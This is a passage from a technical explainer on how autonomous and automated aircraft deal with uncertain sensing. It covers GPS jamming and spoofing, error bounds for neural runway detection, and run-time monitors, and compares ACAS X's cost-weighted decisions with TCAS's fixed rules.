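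The limits on MCAS's authority are probably the more dependable half of the redesign, because they work without anyone having to predict how a sensor will fail. But Boeing could limit MCAS tightly because it only adjusts the feel of the controls in a part of the flight envelope that airliners seldom enter. A fighter's automatic pull-up, or a drone's escape from a hostile aircraft, is useless unless it is forceful. When a function needs that much authority, its designers have to rely far more on detecting false readings.

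The FAA had also approved the original MCAS, so its approval of the new one might not reassure everyone. But it appointed a technical board that included experts from other US government agencies, none of whom had worked on the original certification. The FAA says it and Boeing adopted the board's recommendations.

### Jamming and spoofing

Ice and workshop mistakes are accidental, but people also interfere with satellite navigation on purpose, usually to stop drones and missiles. This interference affects nearby airliners too.

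A jammer broadcasts on the same frequencies as the satellites and drowns out their weak signals. On the evening of 9 November 2026, aircraft over the Netherlands and nearby countries had degraded satellite navigation for about 20 minutes. IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) reports around 50 affected aircraft, while UA.News' *GPS interference over Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* (2026) cites a different analysis of tracking data that found about 80. Seven flights bound for Amsterdam reported problems, and the interference disrupted satellite-based approaches. All seven landed safely with the help of other systems and air traffic controllers, who considered jamming the likely cause.

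The protection-level test works well against jamming, because a receiver that has lost its signals provides no guidance and the crew can see that. Jamming is dangerous when the crew has no other source of guidance. In April 2024, Finnair suspended its flights to Tartu, Estonia, after interference kept two aircraft from landing, and resumed them once the airport had installed equipment that doesn't need GPS.

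GPS disturbances have become much more common near Russia. Latvia's air traffic service recorded 26 in 2022 and 1,228 in the first 11 months of 2025, according to LASI.LV's *Šogad dubultojies GPS traucējumu skaits Latvijas gaisa telpā* (2025).

Spoofing is harder to detect, because the attacker broadcasts imitation satellite signals that lead the receiver to calculate a false position. If the imitations are consistent with one another, the receiver may calculate a small protection level around a place where the aircraft isn't, as on Wednesday's approach. Because the attacker causes this error deliberately, a probability of 1 in 5 million no longer means much. A second GPS receiver doesn't help. As Raphael Monstein, a researcher at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences, explains in Pravda Ukrainy's *Thousands of passenger flight signals jammed over war zones in Ukraine, Middle East*, the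 false signals go to every receiver in the area.

The European Union's document lists jamming and spoofing among the limitations of EGNOS and leaves their detection to local authorities. It also says that integrity is "not compromised" in any of the situations it lists. That claim is reasonable for jamming but hard to accept for spoofing, which is meant to make a receiver report a wrong position without a warning.

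The false position can also persist after the attack ends. GPS World's *GNSS spoofing threatens airline safety, alarming pilots and aviation officials* describes a United Airlines flight from New Delhi in August 2024 that received spoofed GPS signals near the Black Sea. Its reported GPS position was wrong for the rest of the flight and ended up in the Atlantic, but the aircraft landed safely at Newark using its other navigation systems.

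*How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) cites an estimate, from a researcher who tracks GPS interference, that it now affects about 900 flights a day. Because so many onboard systems use GPS, one false signal can disrupt the map, the clocks and the weather radar together, and can trigger a "pull up" warning in an aircraft that is nowhere near the ground. Pilots sometimes silence the terrain alarm, and the president of the international pilots' federation told Hunt he feared they would stop trusting it. Pilots who know they are at a safe height can ignore a false warning, but an automatic recovery system that relied on the same GPS position would start to climb.

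The best defence against GPS spoofing is to compare GPS with a source the attacker can't reach. An inertial system tracks the aircraft's movements with its own accelerometers and gyroscopes, so a radio signal can't affect it directly. But its position estimate drifts, and if the software keeps using GPS to correct the drift, a spoofed signal will gradually shift the estimate until the two agree.

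Even an uncorrected inertial system can detect only large GPS errors. If it drifts by up to 1 nautical mile an hour, its position could be off by 2 nautical miles after two hours. It could still reveal a sudden 30-nautical-mile jump in the GPS position, but not a 200-metre error to one side of the runway, which is five times the horizontal limit for an LPV-200 approach. An airliner can check for an error of that size against the radio beams of an instrument landing system, if the runway has one. A drone landing in a field has no such beams, so it would have to compare its position with camera images of the ground.

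## Can the errors of a neural network that sees for the aircraft be bounded?

A camera is a useful check on satellite navigation because faking satellite signals doesn't change what a runway looks like. The software that finds the runway in the image is generally a neural network, a program that a computer tunes on thousands of labelled examples until its answers match the labels. Nobody writes down rules for recognising a runway, so an inspector can't find out where the network fails by reading them.

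*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) describes a landing system with three stages. First, a network draws a box around the runway, and the software crops the image to that box. Next, the software locates features such as the runway's four corners. Finally, it calculates the aircraft's position by comparing where the corners appear in the image with their known real positions. If the box cuts off part of the runway, the later stages may have too few corners to work with.

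### Errors that depend on the scene

Each error in Costello and Xu's simulated radar had a fixed σ, but a network's error depends on the scene. The network might place a corner to within a pixel on a clear morning and miss by a hundred pixels when snow covers the markings, so an average error would not describe its accuracy in either case. Errors tend to cluster in scenes that are missing from the training images. If the developer collected the test images in the same way, those scenes are missing from the test images too, and the tests underestimate the network's error.

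The network's own confidence score doesn't bound its errors. Zouzou and colleagues note that such scores are often too high or too low. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, warn that a network can be highly confident and badly wrong about scenes unlike its training data. In their example of a common failure, the network placed the far end of a runway 184 metres closer than it was.

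### Turning past errors into a margin

Conformal prediction uses a network's past errors to set a margin around its next prediction. It works with any trained network and doesn't assume that the errors are normally distributed. Zouzou and colleagues applied it to the predicted box around the runway, enlarging it to contain the whole runway with a chosen probability.

The developer sets aside calibration images that the network has not trained on and in which the runway's true position is known. For each image, the software measures how far the runway extends beyond each side of the predicted box. It then sorts these overshoots and picks a high one as the margin for that side.

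Zouzou and colleagues allowed a failure rate, α, of 30 per cent, which they divided equally among the four sides to give 7.5 per cent each. With 999 calibration images (an invented number), the margin for the left side would be the 925th smallest overshoot. If the new image is of the same kind as the calibration images, its overshoot is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore exceeds the margin at most 75 times in 1,000. Failures on all four sides add up to no more than 30 per cent, so

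P(the enlarged box contains the whole runway) ≥ 1 − α = 70 per cent

In tests of two detection networks, the boxes they drew overlapped the runway well but nearly always cut off part of it. The networks scored about 97 and 98 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure, but only 0.8 and 1.3 when the box also had to contain the whole runway. Adding margins, which were set in two different ways, raised this stricter score to between 53 and 57. The enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 73.9 to 77.1 per cent of cases and were only 11 to 16 per cent larger in linear size than the originals.

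A 70 per cent guarantee is enough to demonstrate the method but too weak for landing an aircraft. To meet the limit of 1 in 5 million set for satellite approaches, this version of the method would need at least 20 million calibration images. With fewer, the required rank would fall beyond the largest recorded overshoot, so the method could not give a finite margin.

The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the new image in among the calibration images would not change the probabilities. An image taken in fog is not exchangeable with a set taken in sunshine. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over scenes, so a network with 99 per cent coverage could succeed on every approach to 99 runways and fail on every approach to the hundredth.

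### From pixels to metres

A margin in pixels is not a measure of how far the aircraft might be from where it should be. Valentin and colleagues trained networks to predict each corner coordinate and its uncertainty, σ. Training penalised a σ that was too small for the error or larger than needed. On images held back from training, the average error was between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels, depending on the network. The σ values were slightly too small, and Valentin and colleagues suggest raising them by about 20 per cent for safety-critical use.

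They then adapted the consistency check that satellite receivers use. The runway's four corners give eight measurements, two more than the six unknowns in the aircraft's position and orientation. The software finds the position and orientation that best fit the corners, calculates where the corners should appear from there, and measures how far the network's corners are from those points. If the network has put the far end of the runway 184 metres too close, no position and orientation fits all four corners well. Valentin and colleagues simulated this mistake on their validation images, and the mismatches were clearly larger than normal.

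The check can't detect an error that moves all the corners together. For example, a network that selected a parallel runway of the same size could produce four wrong corners that fit a false position perfectly. Raising σ by 20 per cent would also make the check more tolerant, because the software divides each mismatch by σ. Valentin and colleagues write that a cautious σ keeps the check more sensitive, but their explanation of the mathematics implies the opposite.

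Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, take the next step and calculate protection levels for the camera. For each direction,

protection level = k × σ + g × λ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the position estimate, and k, like the 5.33 in the satellite formula, depends on the permitted risk. The second term allows for a misplaced corner that the consistency check misses. λ is the largest mismatch that could plausibly escape the check, and g is the worst-case position error, in metres, per unit of mismatch.

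The simulated approach was to a runway 50 metres wide and 3 kilometres long, and σ was one pixel. The protection levels 2 kilometres from the runway were as follows:

| Direction of error | Camera alone | Orientation supplied by other instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Along the approach | Over 700 m | Under 140 m |
| Sideways | 24–52 m (range for sideways and height) | About 2.5 m |
| Height | 24–52 m (range for sideways and height) | About 6 m |

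Distance along the approach is hard to estimate from the camera image because, when the runway is seen head-on, moving forward changes the image in nearly the same way as tilting the nose. More reference points would help. At 1 kilometre, using 30 points instead of four cut the along-track protection level from over 400 metres to under 26 metres.

These figures assume that each corner has a fault rate of 1 in 10,000. Satellite operators have years of monitoring data on faults, but developers of runway networks have no equivalent, and Bruvik and colleagues leave measuring the fault rate to later work. They also assume that corners fail independently, so two or more of the four would be wrong in about 6 images in 100 million, which is negligible compared with the permitted risk of 1 in 100,000. If each corner failed once in 100 images, two or more would be wrong in about 6 images in 10,000.

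With four corners, the method can bound the effect of only one bad corner at a time. But a network that mistakes the far end of the runway, as Valentin's did, will usually get both far corners wrong. The independence assumption therefore looks hardest to defend for this failure, which the same research group has called common.

### One image, one approach, one fleet

All these bounds apply to a single image, but an approach produces hundreds. Suppose a bound fails on 1 image in 1,000, and the camera takes ten images a second during the last minute of an approach. If the failures are independent, about 45 per cent of approaches contain at least one bad image, but the error usually lasts a tenth of a second and the navigation software can smooth it out. If low sun causes all the failures and affects whole approaches, 1 approach in 1,000 is bad from start to finish. The failure rate per image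 is the same in both cases, but only the second is likely to cause a crash.

In a real approach, the errors in successive images are probably closer to identical than to independent, because images a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene. The system in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) passes the corner estimates and their calibrated uncertainty to a navigation filter. A filter that treats 100 successive errors as independent will calculate that averaging has reduced the error to a tenth, even if all the images share the same error.

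A developer could get a conformal guarantee per approach by recording the worst error in each of many approaches and ranking those errors instead. But each approach would then count as only one example, so guaranteeing a failure rate of 1 in 5 million approaches would require about 5 million recorded approaches, and the next approach would have to resemble them.

Every aircraft in a fleet carries the same network, so if the network misreads a particular runway at sunset, it may do so for every aircraft that lands there that evening. An average failure rate would not show that these failures happen together, and neither the conformal margins nor the protection levels limit how many aircraft are affected at once.

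### Detecting unfamiliar scenes

The bounds hold only in familiar conditions, so an aircraft needs a way to detect unfamiliar ones. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of runways that the network had not trained on.

One monitor checked whether the system was within its approved operating conditions, called the operational design domain. For this task, the conditions included clear daylight, distinctive runway markings and a position inside a defined approach cone. The image data didn't record the weather, so the monitor checked only the cone. It also needed the aircraft's position from a source such as GPS, which would be a problem if the camera were meant to replace GPS.

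Another monitor detects unfamiliar images by measuring four properties, including brightness and the amount of edges, and rejects an image if any of them is extreme compared with the training images. The last monitor records the network's internal values during correct detections in training, and rejects a detection whose values fall outside that range.

Without monitors, the network got 20.2 per cent of the images wrong, by a fairly strict standard of how closely its box had to match the runway. With all three monitors, the share of images that the network got wrong and the monitors accepted fell to 10.5 per cent. But the monitors also rejected many images that the network had got right. The percentages below are derived from the published results.

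| Monitor | Wrong images rejected | Correct images rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar images | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Rejecting images at random would leave the error rate among accepted images at 20.2 per cent, so the first two monitors did barely better than chance. Most of the apparent safety gain came from using fewer images. This comparison slightly undervalues the operating-conditions monitor, which is meant to enforce a limit whether or not the network would have worked beyond it. Dario and colleagues conclude that the loss of availability is too high for safety-critical use.

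They also tested deliberately spoiled images. With heavy noise, the network was wrong on 82 per cent of images, and the unfamiliar-image monitor rejected every image, including those the network got right. Rejecting them all is a good result if heavy noise is rare. With a medium level of frosted blur, however, the network was wrong on 39 per cent of images, and the same monitor caught fewer than one in six of the mistakes, because the blur caused errors without making the four properties look unusual.

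The detection rates of these monitors are measured per image and are not guaranteed. Dario and colleagues judged each image separately, so their results don't show how often a monitor would miss an entire bad approach. A fleet operator could at least collect the rejected images and check whether a particular runway or time of day keeps appearing.

### Which errors would cause a bad landing?

How dangerous a position error is depends on its direction as well as its size. On a normal three-degree descent, a 140-metre error along the approach changes the aircraft's correct height by only about 7 metres. The same error to one side would put the aircraft well off a runway 50 metres wide. It therefore makes sense to start from what a safe landing requires and work out how much error the network can be allowed.

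A perception contract does this formally. For every true state of the aircraft, x, it specifies a set of permitted readings, M(x). Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define two conditions that a contract must satisfy:

- Conformance: in every approved environment, the network's reading in state x falls within M(x).
- Correctness: if the aircraft is in a safe state and its controller receives any reading in M(x), the next state is also safe.

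If both hold, an aircraft that starts in a safe state remains safe after every image, and so throughout the approach. Successive errors don't have to be independent, because the argument covers the worst permitted reading every time. It would also cover every aircraft in a fleet, as long as each one stayed in the approved environment and behaved as the contract assumes.

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang et al., 2023) used contracts to find the conditions in which an aircraft can touch down safely. It also identified conditions that might break the safety guarantee, such as sun low on the horizon. Knowing these conditions is more useful to an operator than knowing an average accuracy, because the operator can avoid landing towards a low sun.

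Engineers can sometimes prove correctness from the aircraft's dynamics, but conformance is the weak point because they have to test it on images, which may lack the scene that matters. Miao and colleagues encountered this problem with a simulated car that used cameras to follow its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead. They worked backwards from each reading to the true states that could have produced it, and had the car respond to the riskiest one. For example, if a reading of 30 metres could mean a true distance of anywhere from 22 to 35 metres (invented figures), the car would act as if the distance were 22 metres.

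This kept the car safe in 33 of 45 scenarios in which the original system had failed, and lengthened the corrected journeys by only 2.8 per cent on average. Miao and colleagues attribute the other 12 failures to gaps in conformance. The idea may also be harder to apply to landing, because an aircraft can be dangerously low or high, and correcting for one risk increases the other. For a car, a shorter distance to the car ahead is always riskier.

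Training can also take account of the harm that errors cause. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, penalised errors more heavily where they raised the risk of collision, and generated extra training examples for those situations. In a camera system for avoiding other aircraft, this cut the risk of collision by 37 per cent compared with a baseline system, but it did not bound the network's errors.

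*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the absolute conformance condition with probabilities. The method uses recorded runs to estimate a range for how often each perception error occurs, then calculates the highest probability, given those ranges, that a complete run becomes unsafe. It then uses data from a new environment to estimate how likely the ranges are to hold there. For example, the result might be 95 per cent confidence that at least 99 per cent of runs in the new environment will be safe.

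This method comes closer than the others to what a fleet operator needs because it quantifies the assumption that new scenes resemble old ones. But Peper and colleagues tested it only on a simple waypoint-following task and a simulated car climbing a hill. An airline would have to gather new data for each airport and season, and the calculation would still not show whether the unsafe runs would cluster, for example on a single evening.

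### What regulators ask of developers

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has not finished its rules for learned components. It proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025 and a third issue of its guidance on 3 June 2026. The third issue extends to operations with no human present. Its consultation closed on 12 August, according to EASA (2026).

In a conference paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) outlines the evidence it expects from developers. They should control how they collect, select and label data, and show that the data represent the conditions in which the system will operate. They should also state the limits of those conditions and test normal, abnormal and borderline cases within them. Once the system is in service, someone must monitor it for declining performance, changes in the incoming data and unexpected behaviour.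 The paper lists questions for authorities to ask but does not set a maximum error rate.

Some of those questions would be hard to answer from current research. Zouzou, Valentin, Dario and their respective colleagues all ran their experiments on LARD, a public collection of runway images whose training images are synthetic. Dario and colleagues found that 36 per cent of the training images fell outside the approach cone they had defined as the approved operating conditions. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which describes an enlarged version of the collection, notes that studies of vision-based landing typically rely on private data or a single simulator and rarely describe their operating conditions in detail.

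Two standards bodies, SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, have also been working on joint guidance for machine learning in aircraft. It was still in progress in January 2023, according to *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023). EASA's September 2026 paper lists the agency's own documents but doesn't mention whether the joint guidance is finished.

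Fenn and colleagues noted that in 2023 there was no broadly accepted way to determine a learned component's failure rate per flight hour, a gap that a standard for the development process might not fill. One group claimed to have determined the rate for a safety-critical aviation application, but withheld the details of its method. Bruvik and colleagues assumed a fault rate of 1 in 10,000, which suggests that the rate had still not been determined in 2026, at least for runway corners.

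## Should poor awareness forbid a decision or bring it forward?

Nobody yet knows how often a runway network fails, and satellite guidance can drop out in the middle of an approach, so an aircraft will sometimes have to act on doubtful information about its situation. There are two views on how it should do so.

One view is that the machine must pass a fixed test before it may make the decision. Costello and Xu's inequalities work this way, and so does a rule in TCAS. Katz and colleagues note that TCAS doesn't issue a resolution advisory when it is highly uncertain about another aircraft's track. The other view is that staying on course is also a decision, so the machine can't avoid deciding and should weigh each possible state of the world by its probability, then choose the action with the lowest expected loss.

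The two views can lead to opposite actions. Suppose the surveillance drone's range error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 nautical mile, and it estimates that the threat is exactly at the 10-mile escape range. The threat then has a 50 per cent chance of already being inside that range. Under a fixed test, the drone's awareness is too poor for it to decide to escape, so it stays where it is unless its designers have given it other instructions, whereas under the second view it should already have left.

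### A trigger from two costs

Let p be the probability that the threat is inside the escape range. Leaving is a mistake only if the threat is still outside, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_early, where C_early is the cost of acting needlessly. Staying is a mistake only if the threat is inside, so its expected cost is p × C_late, where C_late is the cost of acting too late. The drone should leave when staying costs more, which is when p × C_late > (1 − p) × C_early, or

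p > C_early ÷ (C_early + C_late)

The trigger depends only on how much worse a late escape is than a needless one. If a commander considers it 99 times as bad, the trigger is 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 1 per cent. On a normal curve, 1 per cent of errors lie more than 2.33 standard deviations to one side, so the drone should leave when the estimated range falls to 10 + 2.33σ nautical miles. The last column below shows what happens if a hostile aircraft comes within 11 miles and then turns back, counting only one range reading at the closest point.

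| σ of the range error | Estimated range at which the drone escapes | Time before the 10-mile point, at 300 knots | Chance of a needless escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 metres | 10.5 nautical miles | 6 seconds | About 1% |
| 800 metres | 11.0 nautical miles | 12 seconds | About 50% |
| 1 nautical mile | 12.3 nautical miles | 28 seconds | About 91% |

With worse awareness, the drone escapes earlier and far more often when it doesn't need to. The rule protects the drone from the effects of its poor sensors, but the troops below bear the consequences.

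The FAA also treats a missed warning as worse than a needless one. Its standard for ACAS Xa, the airliner version of the new collision avoidance system, classes an incorrect or missing advisory as a "hazardous" failure and a false one as only "major" (Maggard, 2023, *Collision Avoidance Systems*). For the smallest aeroplanes, the permitted rate of major failures is ten times that of hazardous ones. If this meant that a missed warning was ten times as bad as a false one, the trigger would be 1 ÷ 11, or about 9 per cent. The FAA uses these classes to judge equipment failures, not to set triggers, so this is only a rough guide to how it weighs the two mistakes.

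Regulators took some time to treat a missing warning as a failure with its own severity. To pilots, a system that gives no warning because its information is poor looks much the same as one that has found no danger. The FAA's earlier standard for TCAS listed loss of function but didn't mention the effect of giving no advisory against a real threat. According to Maggard, some applicants still wrongly claimed that an unannounced loss of TCAS had no effect on safety. In 2006, a Boeing 737 and an Embraer jet collided head-on over Brazil after the Embraer's pilots failed to notice that their transponder and TCAS were not operating. Neither crew received a warning, and everyone aboard the 737 died.

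### When another look is worth the delay

The formula compares leaving now with not leaving, but the drone can also wait a few seconds and decide with better information. With the losses still at 1 and 99, and a 2 per cent chance that the threat is inside the escape range, leaving now has an expected loss of 0.98 × 1 = 0.98. If five more seconds of tracking would show whether the threat is inside that range, and the delay would add a loss of 20 if it is, waiting has an expected loss of 0.02 × 20 = 0.4. The drone should wait, even though the probability is above the 1 per cent trigger. If the delay would add a loss of more than 49, it should leave at once.

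A second range reading can also reduce the escape range. If the two readings have independent errors and are adjusted for the threat's movement between them, combining them cuts σ from 1 mile to about 0.7 and the escape range from 12.3 miles to 11.6. A threat at 300 knots covers that difference in about eight seconds. But if the readings share an error, the second adds no information, and the threat has moved closer in the meantime. The value of waiting therefore depends on how much the estimate will improve, which may be very little in a dust storm.

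### How ACAS X chooses

ACAS X applies this reasoning to collisions between aircraft. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how the system's designers do most of the calculation before the aircraft takes off.

A few quantities describe an encounter. For vertical manoeuvres, these are the height difference between the two aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the advisory already in force, and the time until the aircraft are close horizontally. A probabilistic model predicts how each situation might change in the next moment. In this model, the other aircraft speeds up or slows down at random, and the pilot may respond to an advisory quickly or slowly.

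The designers assign a large penalty to a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They assign small penalties to issuing an advisory, strengthening it or reversing its direction. Their software uses a method called dynamic programming, which starts at the moment of the possible collision, when the outcome is known, and works backwards. For each earlier state and each possible advisory, it averages the penalties for the states that might follow, weighted by their probability, and adds the penalty for the advisory itself. In 2012 the calculation covered as many as 10 million states, took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

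In flight, ACAS X updates its estimate once a second. The estimate is a set of possible states, each with a weight, whereas TCAS uses a single best estimate. ACAS X looks up the penalty for every advisory in each state in a table, takes the weighted average and selects the advisory with the lowest average. It can choose from 16 advisories besides issuing none, and it interpolates when a state falls between table entries, according to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021).

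The invented costs below show how the weighting works when the only uncertainty is whether the other aircraft will pass above or below.

| | Climb | Descend | No advisory yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost if the other aircraft passes above | 50 | 2 | 12 |
| Cost if it passes below | 2 | 50 | 12 |
| Average cost if "above" is 70% likely | 35.6 | 16.4 | 12 |
| Average cost if "above" is 90% likely | 45.2 | 6.8 | 12 |

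At 70 per cent the best choice is to wait, and at 90 per cent it is to descend. Poor awareness delays the manoeuvre here, whereas it brought the drone's escape forward, because the uncertainty is about different things. Uncertainty about whether there is a danger is a reason to act sooner, because acting early does much less harm than acting late. But if the uncertainty is about which way to go, that is a reason to hold off while there is still time, because a manoeuvre in the wrong direction can cause the collision.

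Kochenderfer and colleagues found this delay in a simplified version of the optimised logic. When two aircraft are flying level at almost the same altitude, it is best to give no advisory until it becomes clearer which will end up higher. TCAS has no such delay, and the result surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. The simplified logic also gives no advisory in the last five seconds before a collision, because it assumes that pilots take exactly five seconds to respond. The real system allows for quicker pilots, so a very late advisory can still be worth giving.

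ACAS X only approximates the value of waiting. Katz and colleagues explain that its designers compute the lookup table as if the system knew the true state, and account for sensor uncertainty only when the system consults the table in flight. They therefore calculate each entry as if the system will have perfect information when it makes later decisions. If the sensors are poor and will stay poor, the table makes waiting look better than it is.

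### Results against TCAS

Early simulations clearly favoured ACAS X over TCAS. Kochenderfer and colleagues reported 40 per cent fewer alerts and 47 per cent less collision risk. They also give the safety improvement as 54 per cent, which looks like a mistake. The risk ratio fell from 0.0896 to 0.0480, a cut of about 46 per cent, so 54 per cent is the share of the risk that remained.

Later simulations used a more mature version of ACAS Xa. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reproduces the results. They come from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which developed much of ACAS X.

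| Simulated encounters | Near collisions per million with TCAS | Near collisions per million with ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 million | 218 | 174 | 20% |
| 75.2 million | 436 | 363 | 17% |
| 100,000 | 41,060 | 18,730 | 54% |

The largest improvement was in the smallest set of encounters, where near collisions were about a hundred times as common as in the others. The safety gain in the two larger sets was modest. On a further set of about 293,000 encounters, ACAS Xa alerted 52 per cent less often than TCAS and reversed its advice 46 per cent less often. The designers may have given up some of the early safety gain to reduce alerts, although the sets differ too much to be sure. Improving safety while reducing alerts is still impressive, because moving a fixed threshold usually improves one at the expense of the other.

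Lee and colleagues then searched for encounters that an earlier prototype would fail to resolve. They started from 100 situations likely to become dangerous and used software to find the most probable pilot behaviour that would lead to a near collision. They found such behaviour in 18 of them. Because the search deliberately sought failures, this figure doesn't measure how often the prototype fails. In one case the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the pilot began a climb from below the other aircraft. ACAS X reversed its advice, but too late. The simulated sensors had no errors, so the failures came from what the pilots did next, and the search didn't test how well ACAS X handles inaccurate sensor data.

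Flight tests have been much smaller. According to Katz and colleagues, the developers flew 279 scripted encounters with ACAS Xa and later operated it across the United States for nine months. The nine-month trial led to changes in the traffic alerts and the tracking software. Neither test was large enough to confirm the reduction in collision risk.

Airlines have been slow to get the new system. RTCA accepted it as a standard in September 2018, but five years later nobody had applied to the FAA to certify a unit, according to Maggard. European rules did not yet allow ACAS Xa, and EASA's *Implementation of the regulatory needs in support of the SESAR deployment* (2023) proposed allowing it. FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance*, published a year after the Washington collision, reports that US and European regulators have since acted to permit it. The rules still require only TCAS or an equivalent,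 and the NTSB has asked the FAA to require ACAS X on new aircraft and as a retrofit.

### When the probabilities or costs are wrong

An expected-cost calculation, like a fixed test on σ, is only as reliable as its inputs. Suppose a dust storm has raised the drone's true σ from 400 metres to 1 nautical mile, but its software still uses 400 metres. The drone will escape at an estimated 10.5 miles, where the software calculates a 1 per cent chance of being too late but the real chance is 31 per cent.

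Misjudging how bad a late escape is, relative to a needless one, does less damage. If it is really only 9 times as bad, the trigger rises to 10 per cent. The escape range then shrinks from 12.3 miles to 11.3 with a σ of 1 mile, but by only about 420 metres with a σ of 400 metres. People can therefore disagree about the ratio by a factor of ten and still choose nearly the same range if the sensors are good, but the commander's priorities matter much more if they are poor.

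The model can also leave out a situation entirely. In the 2012 simulations, ACAS X issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS during approaches to parallel runways, an increase of more than a third. The designers had not modelled these approaches, in which aircraft deliberately fly close together. The cost table treated two airliners approaching neighbouring runways as aircraft that might turn towards each other. Kochenderfer and colleagues thought a remedy might need more information from the other aircraft. FlightGlobal now lists a separate variant, ACAS Xo, for operations such as these.

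Weighing is also harder to explain. An instructor can tell a crew that TCAS gave an advisory because the other aircraft was 25 seconds away. For ACAS X, the explanation is that descending scored best on average over a set of possible states, and nobody can check that by reading millions of table entries. The crew may not mind, because both systems give the same kinds of instruction. In one simulated encounter, TCAS issued an instruction to descend through the other aircraft's altitude and then reversed it to a climb, while ACAS X issued only "do not descend", which is easier to follow. Certifiers and accident investigators, however, need the explanation.

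### What fixed limits do well

A certifier can read a single threshold, test it on either side and see whether an aircraft obeyed it. This gets harder as thresholds are added. Katz and colleagues point out that TCAS has so many interacting rules that changing one can alter its alerts and collision risk in ways that are hard to predict, and even small changes need extensive analysis. Its rules also produce many alerts in safe traffic. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that in more than four years of US monitoring, 51 per cent of TCAS resolution advisories involved aircraft flying by visual separation with a 500-foot vertical gap. An inspector could trace each alert to a rule, but the rules didn't reflect how those pilots were flying.

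Fixed tests work best when failing one leads to an action known to be safe, such as the go-around at the decision height. Comparing the expected harm of each option would nearly always lead to the same decision there, since a needless go-around does little harm and landing blind can be fatal. The same comparison would also support switching off Auto GCAS when the aircraft's attitude is in doubt, because poor awareness makes acting more dangerous in that case. A good fixed limit is often the result of such a comparison made in advance, so nobody has to trust probabilities computed during the flight.

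Failing the test does not trigger a safe action, because the drone may be left holding station near a hostile aircraft. The case for the cost rule is stronger here, provided that the drone's estimate of its own error is sound.

ACAS X mixes the two approaches. It adds penalties in flight to discourage descents near the ground, but ACAS Xa also keeps TCAS's low-altitude cut-off, Wagner told the NTSB. In the Washington collision, it would therefore have given the jet's crew only a traffic alert, however strong its evidence of danger. A prototype of the helicopter version would have alerted the Black Hawk's crew 73 seconds before the collision, FlightGlobal reports.

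## What should the aircraft do when it knows too little?

A drone that fails Costello and Xu's awareness test still needs a course of action. A pilot who can't see the runway at the decision height flies a go-around. Designers of autonomous aircraft try to provide an equivalent, called a fallback, for other tasks, often as part of a scheme called run-time assurance. In this scheme, a trusted program, the monitor, checks a less trusted one, the controller, throughout the flight. When the controller is about to break a limit, the monitor switches the aircraft to the fallback.

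### A simple monitor for a complicated controller

The controller can be a neural network, an off-the-shelf autopilot or any other software that is too complicated to check fully before flight. Ancel (2022), writing for NASA about small drones, says the monitor must be independent of the system it watches, less complex than that system and less likely to fail.

*A Framework for Airworthiness Certification of Autonomous Systems* (Costello and Adams, 2023) describes a monitor that checks both the data going into the controller and the commands coming out. It first checks the data, for example whether a reading is within a plausible range and changing at a plausible rate. The controller then works out a command, which the monitor checks against fixed boundaries before it takes effect. If the command is acceptable, it goes through. Otherwise, the monitor flags an error or substitutes a safe command.

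Certifiers then don't have to predict everything the controller might do. The monitor always gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can test it with the methods they already use for flight software. This matters most for civil aircraft. Costello and Adams point out that the US military can formally accept the risk of software that falls short of its development standard, but civil certification doesn't allow this.

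Suppose a controller issues a dangerous command once in 100 flight hours, and the monitor or the fallback fails on 1 in 10,000 of those occasions. The aircraft then gets into danger about once in a million hours, even though its controller is poor. This holds only if the monitor's failures are independent of the controller's.

### Switching while there is still room

Like an escape, a fallback takes time and distance, so the monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches the limit. Imagine a delivery drone that must stay inside a permitted area and whose fallback is to brake to a hover. It flies at 20 metres a second and can slow by 2 metres a second every second, so its stopping distance is

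20² ÷ (2 × 2) = 100 metres

If the monitor takes half a second to react, the drone travels another 10 metres, and its estimated position may be off by a further 10 metres. The monitor must therefore switch at least 120 metres from the edge. If it switched at 60 metres, the drone would cross the edge at about 14 metres a second.

At 10 metres a second, the same calculation gives only 40 metres. The switching distance therefore depends on the drone's speed, and the controller can take the drone closer to the edge by slowing it down first.

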